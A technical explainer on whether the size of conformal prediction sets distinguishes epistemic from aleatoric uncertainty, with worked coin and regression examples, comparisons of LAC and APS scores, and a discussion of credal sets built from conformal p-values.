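# Whether Conformal Set Size Distinguishes Epistemic from Aleatoric Uncertainty

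## How conformal prediction sets are built, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of answers, which consists of labels for a classifier and is an interval for a model that predicts a number. The user picks an error rate, say 10 percent, and over many inputs the sets contain the true answer at least 90 percent of the time. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the method, which needs no assumption about the model and only a weak one about the data. The number of computer-science preprints containing the phrase "conformal prediction" rose from 16 in 2018 to 224 in 2023, according to *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024).

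Some inputs get a set with one label and others get a set with five, and many users take a larger set to mean that the prediction is more uncertain. A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is partly random, so that no model could do better (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the model was trained on too little relevant data (epistemic uncertainty). Whether set size can separate the two depends a good deal on how the sets are built.

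### From a model to a set

Most users run the version called split conformal prediction, which keeps the trained model fixed (full conformal prediction, the older and much costlier version, refits the model for every candidate label). It has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data.
2. Take a second part, the calibration set, which contains n labelled examples that played no role in training. Give each a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the true label fits badly with the model's prediction.
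3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Compute the rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. The score at that rank is the threshold.
4. For a new input, score every candidate label in turn and admit those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

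The guarantee rests on a counting argument. As *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, if the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank when all the scores are sorted. Here there are 100 scores, 99 from calibration and one from the new example's true label. The set includes the true label whenever that label's score is among the 90 smallest, which happens with probability 90/100.

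This argument does not require a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even scores made of random noise give valid sets. Such sets are random samples of the labels, large enough to contain the truth at the chosen rate but otherwise useless. When no scores tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91 percent for α = 0.1 and n = 99.

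A calibration set can be too small to give a finite threshold. With 8 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest score, which doesn't exist, so by convention it is set to infinity. Every prediction set then contains every label, regardless of the input, because there is too little calibration data.

### Three scores, and what they do to size

The user chooses the score, and this choice matters more than anything else in the procedure. Two scores are standard for classification. LAC, named after "least ambiguous" classifiers, is one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. APS, short for adaptive prediction sets, ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities from the top down to the label in question.

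Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph the probabilities 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for fox, and calibration has produced a threshold of 0.65 for LAC and 0.95 for APS. Each score needs its own threshold because the two have different scales.

| Label | Probability | LAC score | Admitted at 0.65? | APS score | Admitted at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.40 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
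| Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | no | 0.90 | yes |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | no | 1.00 | no |

LAC returns one label and APS returns two. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a variant of APS that includes the label at which the running sum crosses the threshold, which prevents empty sets. This variant adds the fox, so the same photograph and probabilities can yield a set of one, two or three labels. LAC can also return an empty set when the classifier is almost completely undecided. If the classifier had assigned 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, no label would have reached the required 0.35.

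For numerical predictions, the simplest score is the absolute residual, the distance between the true value and the predicted one. If a model forecasts temperature and the 90th smallest of 99 calibration residuals is 2.5 degrees, a forecast of 18 degrees gets the interval from 15.5 to 20.5. Every other forecast also gets an interval five degrees wide, whether the weather is ordinary or of a kind missing from the records. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the result as a band of constant width around the model.

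Users who want the interval width to vary between inputs must build that variation into the score. One way is to train a second model that estimates the spread of outcomes at each input, then divide the residual by that estimate. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus the threshold times the estimated spread. Calibration still supplies a single threshold for all inputs, so any difference in width between two inputs comes from the second model and has the same interpretation as that model's estimate.

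### p-values and coverage

The same sets can be built from conformal p-values, which keep more detail. A candidate label's p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's own score, plus one for the test point itself, divided by n + 1. Campos and colleagues present this as a test of the hypothesis that the input, paired with this label, fits in with the calibration data. The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-value exceeds α. With 99 calibration scores and α = 0.1, a label whose score equals the threshold has ten calibration scores at least as large as its own, so its p-value is 11/100 and it is included. A label whose score is just above the threshold has nine, so its p-value is 10/100 and it is excluded.

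The 90 percent is an average over all inputs (and over possible calibration sets), so it is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stricter property that the set contains the truth 90 percent of the time for each input. If nine inputs in ten are easy and one is hard, a method that always covers the easy ones and never covers the hard ones still has 90 percent marginal coverage. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case rather than on average.

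No method can deliver conditional coverage for every input without further assumptions about the data. Computing a separate threshold for each group can achieve coverage within groups that the user defines beforehand. Scores also differ in how closely they approximate conditional coverage in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates note that LAC gives the smallest sets on average but covers hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often, and that APS was designed to avoid this.

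Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods, tested the LAC and APS scores on MiceBone, a three-class image dataset in which several annotators' votes give a label distribution for each image. Both scores reached 90 percent marginal coverage, with sets averaging 1.46 labels under LAC and 1.82 under APS. The sets captured at least 90 percent of the annotators' label distribution for 74 percent of images under LAC and 79 percent under APS. APS did modestly better on this measure but produced noticeably larger sets, and both scores fell short on at least a fifth of the images.

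### Exchangeability

The counting argument's one assumption about the data was that the new score was equally likely to land anywhere in the order. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test examples does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are always exchangeable, and so are some dependent sequences. Campos and colleagues observe that text a language model generates word by word is generally not exchangeable.

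If exchangeability fails, the procedure still returns sets, but coverage of at least 1 − α is no longer guaranteed. Campos and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Barber and co-authors that bounds the loss of coverage. For each calibration example, the bound compares the distribution of the whole sequence of calibration and test examples with its distribution after that example and the test example are swapped. The difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of these distances.

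With 99 calibration examples and equal weights, each distance has a weight of 1/100. If the test input comes from a source that shares nothing with the calibration data, each distance is 1, and the lower bound on coverage is 0.90 − 0.99 = −0.09, which guarantees nothing. Inputs unlike anything in the training and calibration data are also the clearest cases of epistemic uncertainty, so the coverage guarantee is weakest where a user would most want a warning. Even where the guarantee holds, it constrains how often the set contains the truth, but not how large the set must be for any particular input.

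### Two coins

If a coin is known to be fair, the chance of heads is one half, and further tosses will not improve the forecast. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome and more data of the same kind does not remove it. If a coin may be bent and nobody has seen it tossed, the best forecast for the first toss is also one half, because there is no reason to favour either side. But a few hundred tosses would reveal the bias and might change the forecast a great deal. The part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the bias is epistemic.

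Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this pair of coins to show that a single probability cannot distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since it is one half for both. The same limit applies to a classifier that outputs one list of probabilities, and to any nonconformity score computed only from that list.

To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, a method has to represent uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and there are three common ways to do this. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over possible models and update it on the data. The resulting posterior is wider when the data leave more models plausible. Ensembles approximate this with less computation. An engineer trains several copies of a model from different random starting points (Hofman and colleagues used ten) and treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. Credal sets collect all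 the probability distributions that remain plausible, without weighting them. One way to build a credal set is to bound each label's probability by the lowest and highest values that any ensemble member gives it.

Each representation has its own usual measures of epistemic uncertainty. For a posterior, these include the variance of the unknown probability and mutual information. Mutual information is based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is (one bit for a fair coin, zero for a certain result). The entropy of the candidate models' average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of their individual predictions is the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it grows as the candidates disagree more. If two ensemble members both output one half, it is zero. If one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still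 one half, but the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The coins make a complete worked example. The figures below assume that, before any toss, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| | Coin known to be fair | Coin never seen tossed | The unseen coin after 50 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for heads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Aleatoric part (bits) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
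| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| Variance of the chance of heads | 0 | 0.083 | 0.002 |

The forecast and the total entropy are the same in all three columns, but the other three rows differ between the coins. With more tosses, the mutual information and the variance shrink towards zero, while the aleatoric part rises towards one bit, the entropy of a fair coin.

The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty for a credal set is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy of any distribution in it. For a coin that has never been tossed, the set includes every bias, from a fair coin (entropy of one bit) to a two-headed one (zero), so the gap is one bit. If tosses narrow the plausible range for the probability of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, the gap drops to 0.03 bits.

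All of these measures are open to dispute. Variance is highest for a coin known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, although someone who has ruled out every bias in between knows more than someone who has ruled out nothing. Mutual information also has critics, and the table shows a possible reason. The measure assigns 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty to the unseen coin, even though by assumption nobody knows anything about how random that coin is.

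The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when a learner has one measurement per example, which makes the uncertainty in the overlap aleatoric. A second measurement separates the classes, so some of what looked like chance was missing information. The distinction is well defined only once the inputs, the labels and the family of models are fixed.

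One reason to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty is that they call for different remedies. Collecting more labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, for which it makes more sense to hedge or abstain. The practical benefit is less clear. When Hofman and colleagues let models choose which examples to have labelled next, total uncertainty guided the choice at least as well as epistemic uncertainty alone, and clearly better on tabular data. They suspect the quality of the estimates may be the reason.

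### Why set size looks like a measure of uncertainty

The practice of reading set size as uncertainty comes from the field's textbooks. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that a large set indicates high uncertainty in the prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates treat size as an indicator of the model's certainty, and illustrate it with three photographs of fox squirrels, each harder to identify than the last. Campos and colleagues write that a good conformal method gives easy cases smaller sets than hard ones. This reasoning is partly right, because easy inputs do get small sets and hard inputs large ones if the scores correctly rank inputs by how badly the model errs on them.

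However, "hard" covers both kinds of uncertainty. Angelopoulos and Bates write that sets grow "when the model is uncertain or the image is intrinsically hard", and a user cannot tell from set size alone which of these applies.

In version space learning, an older and idealised framework in which labels contain no noise, the size of a set of answers measures only ignorance. The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with all the data and returns every answer that at least one of those hypotheses gives. More data can only eliminate hypotheses, so a large set means a lack of knowledge. Conformal sets look similar, but they are built by applying a cut-off to scores, and they have to work on noisy data too. Hofman and colleagues state that conformal prediction does not represent the two uncertainties in a clearly separated way. The theoretical argument for that view is that a single threshold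 reflects noise and model error together.

Some researchers interpret set size the opposite way, taking an empty set as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and a large one as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe methods that return an empty set when an input resembles no class in the training data, and several labels when it resembles more than one.

### Three tests of "distinguishing"

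A quantity could distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty in several senses, and a method may do so in one sense but not another. Three tests separate these senses.

**The contrast test** compares noisy inputs, from a region with plenty of training data but conflicting labels, with unfamiliar inputs, from a region with no training data. A quantity passes if its values on the two kinds of input differ in a consistent direction. The common benchmark for epistemic uncertainty is a looser version of this test. Researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from another source and compute the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Most ordinary test inputs are not especially noisy, so a quantity that rises as much on ambiguous familiar inputs as on foreign ones can do well on the benchmark and still fail the contrast test.

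**The data test** keeps the input fixed and adds training data of the relevant kind. An epistemic signal should fall towards zero however noisy the outcome is, as the mutual information did for the tossed coin, while an aleatoric signal should settle at the level of the noise. A quantity that mixes the two will fall at first and then level off, so a fall alone does not show that a signal is purely epistemic.

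Hofman and colleagues ran such an experiment by continuously training an ensemble of ten decision trees on a stream of synthetic loan applications. After 2,000 applications, they switched abruptly from older, well-paid applicants to younger, lower-paid ones and left the approval rule unchanged. The epistemic measure jumped, then fell as the trees learned about the new group, while the aleatoric measure stayed high. When the researchers introduced the new group gradually, the epistemic measure barely moved. The epistemic measure is therefore a useful signal, but it doesn't detect every change.

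**The single-input test** is whether a user, like the patient, can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart for a single input, without averaging over a test set or retraining. A quantity might pass the other two tests on average over thousands of inputs and still not show whether noise or ignorance put the second label in a particular two-label set. Intervals built from the absolute residual fail this test because their width is the same for every input.

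## Theory: one threshold mixes noise with model error

In their 2019 survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman listed conformal prediction among the methods for which the role of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty was "not immediately clear". In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, Sale, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2025) explain that, for numerical predictions with the absolute-residual score, the calibration threshold combines noise and model error, and a user cannot separate them afterwards.

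### The residual as a sum

Suppose each outcome equals f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the best possible prediction for the input x and ε is random noise that averages zero. The trained model predicts f̂(x), which misses the best prediction by δ(x) = f(x) − f̂(x). The outcome therefore misses the model's prediction by ε + δ(x), and the nonconformity score is

R = |ε + δ(x)|.

If the model is perfect at x, then δ(x) = 0 and the score contains only noise. If the outcome at x has no randomness, then ε = 0 and the score is |δ(x)| every time.

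F(t | x) is the probability that the score at input x is at most t. Calibration examples come from all over the input space, so the distribution of all their scores, F(t), is the average of F(t | x) over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold q is the value at which F(q) = 1 − α. Noise and model error affect q only through this average, and many different combinations of the two produce the same q.

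The decomposition also has a limit, because δ(x) is an error, which is not quite the same as epistemic uncertainty. If the coin that nobody has seen tossed happens to be fair, the forecast of one half has no error, but the forecaster still doesn't know the coin's bias. Errors tend to be larger where ignorance is greater, so the argument holds for epistemic uncertainty on average, but not necessarily at a single input, where a model can be right by luck.

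### Uniform noise, uniform error

Sale and colleagues consider three cases. In the simplest, neither the noise nor the model error varies between inputs, so the local distributions are identical and coverage is 90 percent at each input. They conclude that the interval's width then correctly reflects both uncertainties at each input.

The width reflects the combined effect of noise and model error, but not how much each contributes. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a model's predictions are always 1 too low. The 90 percent threshold is 2.28. A perfect model has the same threshold when the noise has standard deviation 1.39. Better training would lower the biased model's threshold to 1.64 but would not change the perfect model's.

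In this example, the signed calibration residuals average 1 for the biased model and 0 for the perfect one, but taking absolute values discards this difference. Even the signed average can miss model error. If the model were 1 too low on half the inputs and 1 too high on the other half, the signed residuals would also average 0.

### Varying noise, uniform error

When noise varies between inputs, an interval of constant width is too wide where the noise is low and too narrow where it is high. The standard fix is to use a normalised score, which divides the residual by an estimated spread, here the noise's standard deviation σ(x). Sale and colleagues argue that if the noise estimate is accurate and the model error is a constant δ₀, the normalised scores have essentially the same distribution at every input, so a single threshold works for all of them.

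This is true if δ₀ is zero, but not in general. Dividing by σ(x) turns the score into |Z + δ₀/σ(x)|, where Z is the noise rescaled to standard deviation 1, and the term δ₀/σ(x) still varies with x. They miss this because they treat the probability that |ε + δ₀| is at most t as equal to the probability that |ε| is at most t − |δ₀|, which is only a lower bound. With δ₀ = 1, noise of standard deviation 1 and t = 2, the two probabilities are 84 percent and 68 percent.

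Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, had already worked out conditions under which normalising succeeds. The noise must have the same shape everywhere, apart from its scale, and the noise estimate may be off only by a constant factor. The model's error must be zero or a fixed multiple of the noise scale, with the same sign everywhere. A constant nonzero error fails the last condition whenever the noise scale varies.

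In the table's example, half the inputs have noise with standard deviation 0.5, the other half have noise with standard deviation 2, and the model is off by 1 everywhere. Overall coverage is 90 percent under both scores.

| | Quiet inputs | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual: width | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Absolute residual: coverage | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Normalised score: width | 2.9 | 11.5 |
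| Normalised score: coverage | 81% | 99% |

Normalising by the noise moves the shortfall in coverage from high-noise inputs to low-noise ones. A model error of 1 is large relative to noise of 0.5 but small relative to noise of 2, and an interval scaled only to the noise doesn't account for this.

### Noise and error that both vary

In general, noise and model error both vary from input to input. Suppose that on 95 percent of inputs the model is correct apart from noise with standard deviation 1. On the other 5 percent, the outcome has no noise, but the model is off by 5.

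At 90 percent coverage the threshold q is about 1.94. Every score in the bad region is 5, which is above q, so all the coverage must come from the good region. There, 94.7 percent of scores must be at most q, because 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.90. A standard normal variable falls within 1.94 of zero with that probability, so every interval is 3.88 wide. Coverage is 94.7 percent in the good region and zero in the bad one, although the guarantee holds overall.

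Suppose instead that the model's prediction in the bad region is the best possible one, and a fair coin decides whether the outcome lands 5 above or 5 below it. There is no longer any model error, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. The scores in the region are still all 5, so the threshold, the widths and the coverage in both regions stay the same.

The effect of the bad region also depends on the coverage level the user picks. At 94 percent coverage, the intervals are 5.1 wide. At 96 percent, covering the good region alone is not enough, so the threshold jumps to 5 and every interval is 10 wide, even for the 95 percent of inputs on which the model is right.

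Normalising can make matters worse or better here, depending on what the second model estimates. It could estimate the noise alone, perfectly, with a floor of 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero. Or it could use held-out data to learn the typical size (root mean square) of the model's residuals, which is about 5 in the bad region, whatever their cause.

| Score | Width, good region | Width, bad region | Coverage, good region | Coverage, bad region |
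|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 3.88 | 3.88 | 94.7% | 0% |
| Divided by the true noise | 3.88 | 0.39 | 94.7% | 0% |
| Divided by typical residual size | 3.24 | 16.2 | 89.5% | 100% |

Dividing by the true noise gives the narrowest intervals where the model is wrong. Dividing by the typical residual size repairs the coverage and makes the intervals wider where residuals are larger. But noise alone could also produce a width of 16.2 in that region, so the two uncertainties are now mixed locally instead of globally. This repair also needs held-out examples from the region where the model is wrong, and users will often lack them where epistemic uncertainty is highest. For the general case, Sale and colleagues point to scores that add an estimate of model uncertainty at each input.

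### A predictor that ignores a feature

Dewolf's (2024) doctoral thesis, *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, gives an example with both noise and model error at every input. Each input has two features, x₁ and x₂, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The predictor ignores x₂ and forecasts x₁, so it misses the expected outcome by exactly x₂.

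Dewolf derives the density of the absolute residuals, which simplifies to Φ(a + 1) − Φ(a − 1) at a residual of size a, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This smooth curve combines the effects of the noise and the missing feature. He concludes that nobody can sensibly decompose it without further information, because many combinations of distributions produce the same curve.

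Two such combinations are easy to build. The curve is also the density of the absolute value of the sum of a standard normal variable and a uniform variable between −1 and 1. That sum can be pure noise around a perfect prediction or, in a world with no randomness, the contribution of two recorded features that the model ignores.

| | How the outcome arises | What the model misses | Type of uncertainty |
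|---|---|---|---|
| Dewolf's example | x₁ + x₂ + normal noise | x₂ | both |
| Perfect knowledge | x₁ + uniform noise + normal noise | nothing | aleatoric |
| No noise | x₁ + x₃ + x₄, with x₃ uniform and x₄ normal | x₃ and x₄ | epistemic |

In all three worlds, the model forecasts x₁ and the 90 percent threshold is 1.90, so the interval is x₁ ± 1.90. A user who sees only the intervals cannot tell which world produced them.

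Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric can also depend on which features were recorded. If nobody had recorded x₂ in Dewolf's example, the best forecast from x₁ alone would be x₁ + 0.5, and the scatter of x₂ around 0.5 would count as noise. The model's error relative to that forecast would shrink to a constant 0.5. A quarter of what had been epistemic, measured by mean squared error, would become aleatoric, although the model, the data it used and its intervals would stay the same. Dewolf asks whether aleatoric uncertainty should be defined relative to a choice of features. If so, no method that uses only residuals could detect the difference, because it depends on which features the dataset contains.

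### One probability vector

The two coins illustrated the argument for classifiers. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary classifier's output as an estimate of the true label probabilities. The estimate can show that the labels are random, but not how far it is from the true probabilities, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

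Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would show that it means head, but a classifier that was not trained on the word might assign 0.5 to each answer, as it would to each side of a fair coin.

For both the word and the coin, each label has a LAC score of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.65 gives a set of two labels and a threshold of 0.4 gives an empty set. Under APS, one label scores 0.5 and the other 1.0, so a threshold of 0.95 leaves one label in both cases. The set size depends on the score and the threshold, but it is always the same for the word as for the coin. The p-values are also the same if they come from scores such as LAC and APS.

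In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with synthetic data. They placed a test point midway between clusters of examples from different classes, then moved the clusters towards each other. This surrounded the point with more data, which lowered epistemic uncertainty, but it also made the classes overlap more, which raised aleatoric uncertainty. The classifier's probabilities at the point stayed equal across the classes, so their entropy did not change.

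### Mixing is not blindness

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) goes further, claiming that standard conformal scores "primarily capture" aleatoric uncertainty and that intervals can be misleadingly narrow where training data are scarce. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) similarly argues that a classifier's set sizes should mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty, because the scores come from a single set of probabilities. It also notes that nobody has formalised the link between set size and aleatoric uncertainty.

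In the mixture argument, set size does respond to model error, but it changes by the same amount for every input, including those where the model is wrong. In the 95/5 example, the threshold would have been 1.64 if the model's only errors had come from the same noise everywhere. The bad region raised it to 1.94. If more training data then taught the model the right answers there, so that the residuals in the region fell to zero, the threshold would drop to 1.62.

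In *Conformal Prediction*, an essay on financial forecasting, Bianchi finds that his initial suspicion that conformal intervals only measure volatility was half wrong. In linear regression, a held-out residual includes the error in the fitted coefficients as well as the noise, so the threshold includes both. This is why conformal intervals cover better than intervals built from the noise estimate on the training data. On average, the variance due to estimation error is roughly p/n times the noise variance, where p is the number of coefficients and n the number of training examples. With 10 coefficients and 10,000 examples, the ratio is 0.1 percent and the interval's width reflects almost only noise. With 50 coefficients and 200 examples, the ratio is about 25 percent, which widens the interval by about 12 percent. Whether size "primarily" captures noise therefore depends on how much data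 the model had.

The same happens with classifiers. Suppose a binary classifier always gives its top label a probability of 0.8 and the other label 0.2. If the top label is right 95 percent of the time, a threshold of 0.2 is enough for 90 percent coverage under LAC, and every set has one label. If the top label is right only 70 percent of the time, the threshold has to rise to 0.8, and every set has two labels. The larger sets correctly indicate that the top label is less reliable, but the 30 percent of errors may come from random labels or from a poor classifier.

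*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) gives theoretical support for interpreting changes in set size as changes in information. It defines a family of generalised entropy measures based on the size and coverage of prediction sets. The reduction in set size from extra information lies between two members of this family, up to terms for finite calibration data and model error. In Dewolf's example, a model that used x₂ correctly would lower the threshold from 1.90 to 1.64, and this drop measures the feature's value. Measuring it requires comparing two models, because the width of the first model's intervals doesn't show whether a better model exists.

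The claim that set size is blind to epistemic uncertainty is right at some individual inputs. In Bayesian linear regression, the interval widens at inputs far from the training data, and Bianchi notes that the constant threshold of split conformal prediction cannot reproduce this. Classifiers can fail in the same way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier called EfficientNet wrongly labelling one photograph as a typewriter keyboard with 83 percent confidence and another as a stone wall with 88 percent. Under LAC with a threshold of 0.65, each photograph's set would contain only the wrong label. Epistemic uncertainty enlarges the set only where it flattens the predicted probabilities.

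### Where the argument needs a single fitted model

Most of the argument applies to any score, because the residual always equals noise plus error, averaging the local distributions is a law of probability, and split conformal prediction uses a common threshold whatever the score. The single fitted model matters only at the last step, when the threshold becomes a set for a particular input. If the score uses nothing at that input except one prediction or one probability vector, the set cannot depend on how much other plausible models would disagree. Bianchi attributes this to the construction, in which every residual comes from the same fit and the procedure doesn't average over the fits that other training samples would have produced. The threshold therefore reflects the error of this one model.

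Three kinds of extra information get around this restriction, at different costs: repeated labels, refits and ensembles.

**Repeated labels.** If a laboratory measures every calibration outcome twice with independent noise, the two signed residuals at an input are ε₁ + δ(x) and ε₂ + δ(x). Their difference contains only noise, and half the squared difference equals the noise variance on average. Their product equals δ(x)² on average, because the noise averages out. In the 95/5 example, the mean squared residual is 2.20, and repeated measurements would split it into 0.95 from noise and 1.25 from model error. For classification, Javanmardi and colleagues use calibration data with several annotations per input to estimate the true label probabilities. Such data separate noise from model error only at inputs with repeated labels, and many outcomes, such as whether a patient relapses, occur only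 once.

Full conformal prediction refits the model with the test input included under each candidate label. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the resulting rise in that label's probability its formability. They prove that, for a Bayesian model, a label's probability times its formability equals the variance of that probability across plausible models, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. For the coin never seen tossed, the forecast for heads is 1/2, and observing one head raises it to 2/3. The formability is therefore 1/6, and multiplying it by the probability of 1/2 gives 0.083, the variance given earlier for this coin. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises the forecast only from 0.500 to 0.505. For a coin known to be fair, the forecast does not change.

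The sets from full conformal prediction can therefore grow where few data constrain the refit. But full conformal prediction also trains on more data than split conformal prediction, which improves the model and shrinks the sets, so their size mixes the two effects. Zargarbashi and colleagues separate these effects in the size gap between the two methods. Their exact decomposition requires Bayesian updating, which is intractable for deep networks, so they approximate it there.

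The members of an ensemble can define a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents ignorance directly. Javanmardi and colleagues give an example in which the probability of label A lies between 0.6 and 0.7, that of B between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} must then contain the truth with probability at least 0.9 for this input. A single probability vector can't give this guarantee, because it puts no bound on its own error. For regression, *CREDO* (2026) uses credal sets to divide an interval's width into noise, epistemic inflation and calibration slack, so that a user can inspect each separately.

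Even with a good credal set, the size of the prediction set may not separate noise from ignorance. The method of Javanmardi and colleagues includes each label with some probability, chosen to minimize the expected size while reaching the required coverage under every distribution in the credal set. At 90 percent coverage, a coin known to be fair needs inclusion probabilities that average 0.9, so the expected size is 1.8. For the coin never seen tossed, the credal set runs from always landing tails to always landing heads, so each label needs an inclusion probability of 0.9 and the expected size is again 1.8.

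Ignorance of the label probabilities enlarges these sets only when knowing them better would have favoured one label. If a coin is known to land heads 90 percent of the time, the set needs only "heads" and has size 1. If the chance of heads is known only to lie between 50 and 90 percent, the expected size rises to 1.8, the same as for the fair coin.

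## Theory: what the full list of conformal p-values adds to set size

Set size at a single error rate discards most of what a conformal method computes. The method gives every label a p-value, and the prediction set records only which p-values exceed α. Suppose a classifier chooses among four labels, and two inputs get these p-values, sorted from largest to smallest:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 |
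|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Input B | 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At α = 0.05, both inputs get the set {1, 2}, but label 2 is a serious candidate for input B and only a marginal one for input A. About six in ten calibration examples fitted their true labels at least as badly as label 2 fits B, while only about one in ten fitted theirs at least as badly as label 2 fits A.

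Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, use a similar pair of inputs to argue that set size is too coarse. They treat the whole list of p-values as a credal set. The credal sets described so far came from ensembles, but this one needs only a single trained classifier and a calibration set, so it is not obvious that it can reflect ignorance about the label probabilities.

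### Turning p-values into a credal set

Cella and Martin published the construction in 2022 for full conformal prediction. It has four steps:

1. Compute the p-value of every label.
2. If the largest p-value is below 1, raise it to 1.
3. For any group of labels, take the largest p-value in the group as an upper limit on the group's total probability.
4. Collect every probability distribution that respects all these limits.

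For input A, labels 2, 3 and 4 can have a total probability of at most 0.10, and labels 3 and 4 can have at most 0.01. So label 1 has a probability of at least 0.90, and labels 1 and 2 together have at least 0.99. For input B, the corresponding minimums are 0.40 and 0.96. The limits on all other groups of labels follow from these.

Step 2 is necessary because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to 1. If the largest p-value were 0.03, step 3 would cap the total at 0.03, and no distribution would qualify. Cella and Martin use the term "consonance" for the condition that the largest p-value equals 1. Consonance holds automatically with the absolute-residual score, because the predicted value has a residual of zero and no calibration residual can be smaller. It often fails in classification.

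*Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) describes two methods, proposed by Cella and Martin, that raise the largest p-value to 1. One divides every p-value by the largest, and the other changes only the largest. If the p-values are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, dividing gives 1, 0.20 and 0.04, which adds the middle label to the set at α = 0.15. Changing only the largest leaves the middle label out, so it gives smaller sets.

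Chau and colleagues prove that raising only the largest p-value leaves non-empty prediction sets unchanged and adds the top label to empty ones. Coverage cannot fall, because no set loses a label. However, empty sets can no longer be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Getting the prediction sets back

Caprio and colleagues proved that, in full conformal prediction, one can recover the prediction sets exactly from the credal set. The prediction set at error rate α is the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in the credal set assigns probability at least 1 − α.

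The lowest probability that the credal set allows for any set of labels is one minus the largest p-value among the labels left out. This minimum is at least 1 − α exactly when every label left out has a p-value of α or less, so the smallest adequate set contains exactly the labels whose p-values exceed α. For input B at α = 0.05, leaving out label 2 lowers the minimum to 0.40, while leaving out only labels 3 and 4 keeps it at 0.96.

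Caprio (2025) points out in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* that split and full conformal prediction generally produce different sets at finite sample sizes. Caprio and colleagues wrote that the sets are the same, and so did not treat the split version separately. Chau and colleagues gave a proof for the split version, which most users run.

By this result, the data and the nonconformity score determine the credal set, and α then determines which prediction set to derive from it. Set size at one α therefore gives only part of the information in the credal set.

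### Summaries of the credal set

Caprio gives a reason to measure uncertainty with something other than set size. Conformal sets depend only on the order of the nonconformity scores, so squaring positive scores would not change the sets. An interval three times as wide as another therefore does not represent three times the uncertainty, unless the user has chosen a scale on which width measures something that matters. The probabilities in a credal set already have a scale.

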